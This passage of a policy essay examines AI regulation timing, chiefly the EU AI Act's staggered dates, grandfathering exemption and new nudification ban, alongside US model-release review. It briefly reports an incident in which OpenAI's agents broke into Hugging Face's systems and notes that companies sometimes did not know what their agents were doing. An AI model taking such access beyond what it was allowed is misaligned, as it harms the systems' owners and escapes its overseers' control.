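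But a request for information doesn't protect anyone by itself. On November 6, almost four months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the questions by saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. An agency with good legal powers can therefore use up a four-month buffer just finding out what happened.

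Improvising powers during the buffer creates other problems. An article in Lawfare criticises the US government's review of model releases after Mythos. It accepts that some review will probably be necessary, but argues that an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. A review that covers only releases also misses the dangers of models companies use internally. Congress could settle the standards and the legal authority before the next such model appears, while there is more time to debate them.

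Sometimes there may be no buffer. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. Several threats could arrive together, or defences could prove too hard to build in time. In their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could undo a policy that relies on restricting access. Toner says anyone who takes her argument as a reason to relax has misunderstood it, and she doesn't apply it to AI systems that escape human control, because people have far less experience with that danger than with misuse.

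### Two timetables in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets an earlier timetable for developers of general-purpose models than for high-risk uses of AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the dates as amended in July 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of the uses and practices those dates apply to.

| Rules | Apply from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
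| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | December 2026 | Added in 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs and scoring credit | December 2027 | August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | August 2027 |

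Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The Commission can now evaluate a model before its release, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers are suited to limiting proliferation because officials can use them before anyone outside the company has a copy of the model.

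The Commission needs accurate information to use these powers well. In an open letter to EU leaders, three research and advocacy groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The EU's stated reasons for setting later dates for high-risk uses were that standards and authorities were late, not that employers were slow to use AI in hiring. Employers can already use tools that screen CVs, rank candidates and evaluate interviews. Someone who loses a job to a faulty ranking in 2026 is harmed even though most other employers don't use such a tool yet. That person may have a claim under other laws, such as data protection law, but can't rely on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

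The postponement also gives suppliers 16 more months to qualify for an exemption that continues after December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the European Union regulation's preamble, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as the provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the deadline. A supplier could sell one copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same tool to other private employers in 2030 without meeting the new requirements.

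This is a small version of the entrenchment that worried Collingridge, because the law is hardest to apply to systems that predate it. The exemption may matter less for AI than for lifts or toys, since AI suppliers often update their products. But it gives suppliers a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

The ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent shows that the EU can move faster. The regulation's preamble describes the need for it as "urgent", and the ban began to apply on December 2, less than five months after the EU adopted the regulation. It covers systems intended for this purpose, and others that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. On the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification"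 apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine years had passed since the word "deepfake" appeared, so most of the delay came before the EU decided to act.

EU law does less about emotional reliance. The Act already bans some manipulative techniques, and since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. But a person can know that a chatbot is a machine and still become dependent on it. On November 16, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions as one possible subject for future work, according to Uuk. ChatGPT was almost four years old by then, so the assumption that law needs only 24 months seems too optimistic for this harm.

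The high-risk dates had not changed again by early December 2026. The Commission was asking for comments on a template for assessing effects on people's rights, which some users of high-risk systems must still do from December 2, 2027. Legal 500 points out that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another extension. But the EU has already agreed to one extension, and companies will ask for another if the standards are late again.
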